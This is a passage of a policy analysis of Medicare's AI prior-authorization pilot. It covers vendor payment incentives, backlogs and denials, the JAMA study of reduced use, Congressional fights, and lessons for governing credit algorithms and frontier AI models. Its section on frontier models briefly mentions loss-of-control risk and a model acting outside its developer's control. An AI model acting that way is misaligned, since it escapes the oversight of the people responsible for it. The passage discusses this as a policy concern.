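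The vendor is not paid if it approves the request on a resubmission within 120 days, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal over the claim. In either case, CMS takes back any payment it has already made. The vendor also bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions and can earn only one payment per patient for a given service. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these terms as safeguards that encourage vendors to decide correctly the first time.

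This example uses invented figures to show how strong the safeguards are. Medicare usually pays $1,000 for an injection, and its contractors denied 4% of claims in 2025, which leaves an average of $960 per claim. A 25% share of that is $240. Two vendors each receive 1,000 requests, of which 100 do not meet Medicare's criteria. The careful vendor denies only those 100. The careless vendor also denies 100 requests that it should have approved, has 30 of those denials reversed, and gets the lowest quality score.

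| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denials | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong denials | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong denials later reversed | 0 | 30 |
| Denials that earn a payment | 100 | 170 |
| Payment per denial | $240 | $216 |
| Total | $24,000 | $36,720 |

The careless vendor earns $12,720 more. It would earn less than the careful one only if doctors got at least 89 of its 100 wrong denials reversed. If each resubmission cost $50 to review and doctors resubmitted all 100, the careless vendor would still earn $7,720 more.

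The quality score is therefore a weak deterrent, since it can reduce payments by at most 10%. A vendor would lose far more if CMS used its powers to audit decisions, withhold payment, demand a corrective action plan or remove the vendor from the pilot. These powers deter wrong denials only if CMS notices the denials and acts on them.

A Medicaid plan would have trouble defending such a contract under the federal ban on rewarding reviewers for denials of necessary care. CMS could answer that it intends to pay only for denials of care that fails Medicare's criteria, but the formula pays the same for a wrong denial that nobody challenges as for a correct one.

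### The first three months

Most public information about the vendors' performance comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. The EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October.

The pilot started before all the vendors were ready, according to records described in Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was finished. CMS kept to its start date, and Innovaccer was still working on some features in April.

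Between February 6 and March 17, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about their performance. The table summarizes the letters and replies as reported in Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
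| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal was still not working after an extension to February 5; CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payment | None published |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no prior authorization decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denial patterns raised questions | None published |

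EFF reports that CMS also required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. Zyter said its problems had not affected the clinical review, but a sound review does not help a patient whose doctor never learns the result.

The longest delay EFF found in the records was 83 days for a single request. It also found that two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. Medicare Advantage plans denied 7.7% of requests in 2024, but they review a much wider range of care. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so Virtix's high denial rate could mean that it was finding a lot of waste. Fewer than 20,000 patients may have gone without care, because doctors could resubmit denied requests.

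In a March survey about Innovaccer, some doctors reported patients in severe pain waiting weeks for an answer, and one had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that a claim needs. In April, 16 hospitals surveyed by Washington's state hospital association reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a KFF Health News report (Tahir, 2026), includes similar accounts from doctors.

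These accounts come from people who lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, and people with complaints are the most likely to answer a survey. But CMS's own letters confirm the backlogs and missing decisions, so the reports of long delays are credible. The evidence that vendors denied *necessary* care is much weaker. CMS questioned Virtix's denials, but no published document shows what a second reviewer found in the files.

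The records also contain little about the AI. EFF asked for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. EFF's case page lists none among the released records, although CMS is still handing over documents. Without such tests, outsiders cannot tell whether Virtix's denials were due to its software, its clinicians or the requests themselves.

### The fall in use

The first independent evaluation appeared in the medical journal JAMA on October 26, 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients. They compared how often patients in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country received the targeted services each month from January 2024 to June 2026.

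According to University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, use in the pilot states fell relative to the trend elsewhere, and most sharply at first:

| Services | First six months | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | 15% lower | 21% lower | 9% lower |
| Other targeted services | About 20% lower | 21% lower | 18% lower |

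Use of these services was changing anyway, so the pilot's effect has to be judged against other states. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, a physician's blog post, gives the study's unadjusted changes. Injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. This put the pilot states about 18% below the level they would have reached by following the others (93 versus 114, from a starting level of 100). The researchers' own estimate was 15%.

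They also checked services that CMS had planned to include but never did. If something else had reduced care in the six states, such as a weak economy, use of these services should have fallen too. The researchers found no significant change, which supports the conclusion that prior authorization caused the drop. However, use of these services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a relative drop of about 7%. That may be chance, but it could also mean that something else caused part of the fall in the targeted services.

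The University of Minnesota describes the study's patients as traditional Medicare patients, while Levin-Scherz says the data were not limited to people in Medicare. If other patients were included, the drop among those in the pilot was probably larger than 15%, because the 15% figure would also cover patients who did not need prior authorization.

The study cannot show whether the missing care was needed, because the researchers could see from health records that a patient did not have an injection but had no judgment on whether that patient met Medicare's criteria. If doctors would have given 100 injections without the pilot and gave 85 with it, the study would report a 15% drop. That figure would be the same whether the injection would have helped none of the 15 missing patients or they were in pain and their doctors gave up on the paperwork.

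The study also does not separate denials from other reasons for the drop. Some doctors may have stopped offering the treatments, and some patients may still have been waiting for an answer. The researchers suggest that the effect faded because vendors fixed early problems, doctors learned what the reviewers wanted, or both. Delays could also explain part of the fading. An injection postponed from March to April lowers the first quarter's figure and raises the second's, so neither quarter necessarily shows the lasting effect.

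Medicare may end up paying for a lot of extra paperwork with little change in treatment if doctors mainly learned to fill in the forms. Barnett, a physician, raised this possibility in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The pilot would look much better if the paperwork had deterred mostly wasteful requests. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save Medicare money.

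Deciding between these possibilities requires a blind review of patients' files, like the one that could measure wrongly ended nursing home stays. This one would also have to include patients in the pilot states who had similar back pain but whose doctors never made a request. Researchers could then compare later pain, surgery and opioid prescriptions in the pilot states and elsewhere.

### Whether oversight by contract worked

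One strength of CMS's oversight was its speed. CMS wrote to Genzeon five weeks after the launch and to all four vendors within eleven weeks. The contracts already required vendors to report data and allowed CMS to withhold their pay, so it did not need a new statute or a court order. By contrast, CMS published the first audit results under its 2023 Medicare Advantage rule 18 months after the rule took effect. Genzeon and Zyter reported that they had fixed most of their problems. The published warning letters do not include any to the vendors in Oklahoma and Texas, which suggests that the pilot's design did not make the backlogs inevitable.

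CMS could have prevented much of the early harm. Innovaccer had warned the agency that the software was not ready, and CMS could have delayed the launch in Ohio or first required each vendor to pass a test with real doctors' offices. Medicare's coverage criteria could not have prevented this harm, because they define which care Medicare pays for and set no standards for a reviewer's portal. The three-day target applied from the first day, but it did not ensure that the staff and software needed to meet it were in place.

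CMS also caught the problems that are easiest to count, such as unsent letters and late decisions, but wrong denials are harder to find. A clinician was supposed to review every denial that Virtix issued, but this requirement did not prevent the pattern that CMS questioned. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that such reviews reliably catch software errors, and CMS's guide neither sets a minimum review time nor requires vendors to test whether their clinicians catch these errors. CMS says that it regularly audits the vendors' decisions, but it does not appear to have published the results, which could show whether Virtix was finding waste or denying care that patients were entitled to.

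The payment formula would be the easiest part to fix. CMS could pay a fixed fee per review, as it effectively does with its ordinary contractors, so that vendors gained nothing from wrong denials. But CMS would then pay for reviews that saved nothing, and vendors would have less reason to look hard for waste. CMS could reduce that problem with a bonus for accuracy, measured on a random sample of both approvals and denials.

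Public disclosure also came from outside the contracts. CMS sent its warnings in February and March, but the public could not read them until October, after EFF had sued. Patients and doctors in Arizona could not have known in February that CMS had found the same failures they were experiencing.

### Congress and the December deadline

CMS created the pilot in July 2025 with a Federal Register notice, which it did not submit to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then cancel them through a fast-track procedure. In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether the notice counted as a rule, according to a background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

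The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent agency, argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 12, 2026), reasoning that the notice imposes new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare pays their claims. GAO has also held that non-binding guidance can be a rule under the act. By that reasoning, CMS's 2024 memo on algorithms in Medicare Advantage might also be a rule, and its opponents could make the same argument.

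GAO's decision did not stop the pilot, but it allowed Congress to vote on repealing it. Democrats introduced a resolution on May 20, MedCity News (2026) reported. On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). Even if both houses had passed the resolution, it would have needed President Trump's signature or a veto override.

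Opposition in the House has come from both parties. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar the use of federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. That would probably not end the pilot by itself, because the CMS center that runs WISeR has its own long-term funding outside the yearly spending bills. The outcome depends on whether Congress puts the ban into the next spending law, which was still undecided when lawmakers returned in November. If Congress leaves it out, Democrats can try again after they take control of both houses in January. Levin-Scherz notes that a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the program. A ban inside a large spending bill would be harder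 for Trump to veto than a separate repeal.

If the pilot survives, it may grow, since CMS has said that it may add vendors, regions and services. Its June 2025 planning document, which EFF obtained, lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulance transport among the possible additions. A three-day wait is tolerable for most back injections, but even the two-day route for urgent requests would be far too slow for an air ambulance.

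## What carries over to general AI governance

CMS didn't need a new AI law to tell Medicare Advantage plans how to use forecasting software, because Medicare law already defined who qualifies for a nursing stay. Lenders, employers and the developers of powerful AI models work under very different rules. How far the coverage experience applies to them depends on which conditions allowed existing benefit law to govern algorithms.

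### Six conditions

Existing benefit law protected patients best where six conditions held, and each of them was missing or weak in at least one of the failures.

- There was an identifiable decision. Ruth Alder's plan must notify her that payment will stop on day 18, so she knows what to challenge. In Arizona, doctors in Medicare's AI pilot had nothing to challenge while the vendor sent no decision letters.
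- The law defined a correct decision. Medicare asks whether Alder needs daily skilled care. For home care in Arkansas, the only standard was apparently the formula itself.
- Someone was responsible. Alder's plan owes her the benefit even if a vendor's forecast was wrong. Anne Evans's self-funded plan would owe her nothing for an injury that a wrongful denial caused.
- There was a record. The inspector general could find wrongful denials that nobody had appealed because the patients' files existed. But if an unsure reviewer lets a forecast decide, the file may not show it.
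- The patient could appeal in time. Alder can get an outside review within days, but Dolores Millam waited months for a judge, and most patients never appeal.
- A regulator could inspect. CMS caught the missing letters in its pilot within weeks because its contracts made vendors report data. No state commissioner can inspect Evans's plan.

A wrongful refusal breaks the law only if there is a decision, a standard and a responsible party, and nobody will find out about the violation without a record, an appeal or an inspector. Medicare Advantage meets all six conditions on paper, but no public data show that wrongful denials fell after the 2023 rule, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee good results.

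The table applies the conditions to a refused loan and to the release of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models.

| Condition | Medicare nursing stay | Refused loan | Release of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision about an individual | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal standard for a correct decision | Daily need for skilled care | None for who deserves credit, but lenders may not discriminate | None |
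| Responsible party | The plan | The lender | The developer, and anyone who misuses the model |
| Record | Medical file | Application, credit report and score | Mostly the developer's own tests |
| Appeal | Outside review within days | No outside appeal; the applicant can dispute data or sue | Nobody has a decision to appeal |
| Regulator able to inspect | CMS | Federal and state lending regulators | No general federal power; some states require reports |

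### Credit: reasons without a right to a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has entitled applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, though it does not say who should get a loan. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

Suppose a man applies for a car loan from a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 12%. The lender's model starts at 5% for a typical customer, then adds four points for a missed payment, three for his card balances, two for his short time in his job and one for the age of the car, for a total of 15%. If the lender gives the missed payment as a reason, he can check it. If it belongs to someone with a similar name, he can have it corrected, and his estimate falls to 11%,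 below the limit. If the lender says only that his risk was too high, he will probably never find the mistake.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied this duty to machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that an opaque model is no excuse. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender using the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for a refusal, may not tick the nearest box if the true reason is something else. If the model had marked Reyes down for the kinds of shops where he uses his card, "insufficient income" would be a false reason.

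Like CMS's 2024 memo, the circulars applied an existing duty to new software, but they were stricter about results that cannot be explained. A Medicare Advantage plan may use a forecast it cannot explain as long as the patient's condition justifies the decision, while a lender may not lawfully use a model to deny an applicant unless it can determine the reasons for the model's result.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 documents at once, without public comment. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the agency did not criticize any particular interpretation but objected to guidance that adds to companies' burdens.

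The duty survives because it comes from the statute. NCLC noted in May 2025 that Regulation B and its official interpretations had not changed, and that courts could still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. The practical loss is in enforcement, because the CFPB also said it was doing less and leaving most of it to others. Reyes can sue, but he would first have to suspect that the lender's stated reason was false. If CMS withdrew its memo on algorithms, Alder would be in a similar position, because the regulation would survive but fewer people might be checking compliance.

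Credit law also does less than Medicare law to ensure good decisions. A lender that truthfully cites the age of the car has met its duty to give reasons, even if the applicant cannot see why the car's age matters. The true reason is also sometimes hard to define, because when a model's inputs interact, two reasonable methods of calculating how many points each input adds can rank the reasons differently.

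Insurance law could still borrow the rule by requiring denial letters to name a forecast whenever the reviewer relied on it. Patients would then learn about the borderline cases that benefit law handles worst. Reviewers could omit the forecast, but they would be making a false statement, which is easier to punish than undisclosed reliance on one.

### Frontier models: no decision to review

Suppose a developer releases a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The people who fall ill never applied for anything, and no appeal would help them. Harm could also occur before release if someone steals the model or it acts outside its developer's control while staff use it internally.

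The government has already used existing law to restrict frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suspend access to its newest ones. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. It could act quickly, but no public standard defined when a model was too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

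Several 2026 proposals would create such a process. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends duties for developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would report serious incidents within 15 days and regularly hire an independent evaluator. The framework also sets out options for letting an agency block a model, including one in which the agency could do so only through a court.

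Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes in more detail:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when training or internal use begins, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
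- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both steps are voluntary.

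Benefit law could not supply any of these checks, because it starts with a decision about a patient. It also cannot supply the standard for when an agency should act. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if evaluators found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which is far less precise than benefit law's test of a daily need for skilled care. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task, and 15 of the 50 with the model's help succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 without it. No law establishes whether that difference is significant enough to stop a release, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

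Amodei has compared AI regulation to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a company tests a drug for a stated condition, while a general-purpose model has no single use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. A testing law would therefore have to give an agency room for judgment that Medicare's reviewers mostly do not need.

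Some lessons about reviewers do carry over. Medicare's pilot gives its vendors a financial reason to deny too much. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator gives that evaluator the opposite incentive, because one that finds too many dangers may lose the client. Anthropic's framework acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign them at random. An agency could also test evaluators by giving them a model with a deliberate fault, much as researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians.

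A regulator's capacity matters just as much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Innovaccer, the pilot's Ohio vendor, similarly planned to approve every request until its software was ready. Automatic approval costs Medicare some money when the request is for back injections, but for a dangerous AI model it would remove the check when the agency was most overloaded.

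Amodei also heads a company that his proposals would regulate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently ahead in the commercial race. These concerns are a good reason for a public body to set the thresholds and appoint the evaluators, but a weaker objection to the proposals themselves, since mandatory testing and a power to block models would take decisions away from Anthropic too.

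These checks would supplement the law that applies after harm occurs. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Colorado's cross-sector act took a different approach with insurers, treating those that follow an older insurance law as compliant with it.

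### Sector rules or one AI law

Ramzanali and Lenhart make the most recent case against relying on existing law. They argue that the government builds up "regulatory debt" when it governs new technology with laws written for other industries, much as programmers build up technical debt when they keep patching bad code. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection.

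The coverage experience partly supports the case for new AI statutes, because benefit law placed no testing duties on the makers of forecasting software. But a new agency could not have determined whether Frances Walter still needed nursing care on day 17. That required Medicare's criteria and someone who could read her medical notes.

The Trump administration's March framework would instead leave AI to existing agencies and general law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors light-touch legislation that addresses the main concerns and could avoid a presidential veto. Supporters of relying on existing agencies can point to CMS's 2023 rule and the Labor Department's settlement with UMR, neither of which needed an AI statute. But agencies can stop using their powers, as the CFPB's retreat shows.

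Comparisons between countries do not settle the dispute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that rules from existing regulators can fit each sector's harms, but only if those regulators have enough authority and resources. That authority varies even within US health coverage, and cross-sector laws can also be underfunded, as Colorado's small enforcement budget shows.

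Most governments do not rely only on sector-specific rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines and other instruments in places such as Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Only 25 governed a single sector, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no such instruments. The count includes non-binding guidelines, so it does not measure how many rules companies must obey.

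AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are a problem for both existing benefit law and the new AI statutes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, AI regimes cover data and models, and mostly outputs too, but none covers the agent at the moment it acts. Existing benefit law would still apply if an agent denied Alder's care, but not if it deleted her records or paid the wrong nursing home. Other laws might apply to those acts, but each would need its own standard and its own responsible party.

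### Combining the two

A general law could give agencies powers to inspect software and demand documentation, while each sector's agency decided what counts as a correct decision. In 2023 Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, proposed a version of this in which federal agencies would get new powers to demand information about algorithms and to set rules for the most consequential ones in their own fields.

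The two parts would work together in the earlier example of a vendor whose forecasts were too short for 300 disabled patients and 150 others. A regulator could use the general law to get these figures from the vendor, and then use the coverage standard to establish that ending payment on the forecast date would be wrong for all 450 patients, including the 150 whom a ban on discrimination would not protect.

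Colorado's 2026 act has some of these features. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Mintz, describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. Developers must document their systems' uses and limits, and Mintz expects vendors across the country to adopt similar practices because Colorado customers will demand them. But the act exempts most health insurers from most of its duties, so the documents may never reach the insurance commissioner, who could judge whether a nursing stay ended too early. A combined law would have to give the commissioner access to them.

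A general AI law would reliably reach self-funded plans only if Congress passed it, and current drafts are not aimed at those plans. One draft that circulated in June focuses on frontier developers and does not directly cover most companies that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

The combined model also fails if the sector agency loses interest, unless someone else, such as a state attorney general, can use the inspection powers. In fields such as hiring or renting, where the law sets no standard for a correct decision, documentation can reveal discrimination or a false stated reason but not an ordinary bad decision. Frontier models have no sector agency, so they would need their own regulator and standard.

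### Is health insurance too unusual?

The main objection to drawing lessons from health coverage is that it had unusually dense rules and appeal rights before insurers began using algorithms. Ramzanali and Lenhart make a similar point about FINRA, the industry body that oversees US stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed FINRA as a model for AI, but they argue that it works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version would have no comparable law to enforce.

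Health coverage provides a test because the same software can be used under detailed rules or sparse ones. CMS could apply detailed criteria to Alder's nursing stay, but the rules on hearing aids and on Evans's employer plan are much sparser. Existing law was weaker wherever its rules were sparser, so the objection is right that CMS's success in applying old rules does not show that existing rules are enough for hiring or tenant screening.

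Detailed rules don't guarantee accurate decisions, in health insurance or elsewhere. Unemployment insurance also has legal criteria, written notices and appeals, but from 2013 to 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any review by staff. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. The right to appeal had not stopped the errors, partly because many people never saw the notices. As with Medicare Advantage denials, the most reliable error rate came from reviewing the files afterward.

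Legislatures can also create the missing conditions in a field with few rules, without defining AI. In 1976, Congress gave rejected loan applicants a right to specific reasons without deciding who deserves a loan. Almost half a century later, the CFPB was able to apply that right to machine learning without a new statute.
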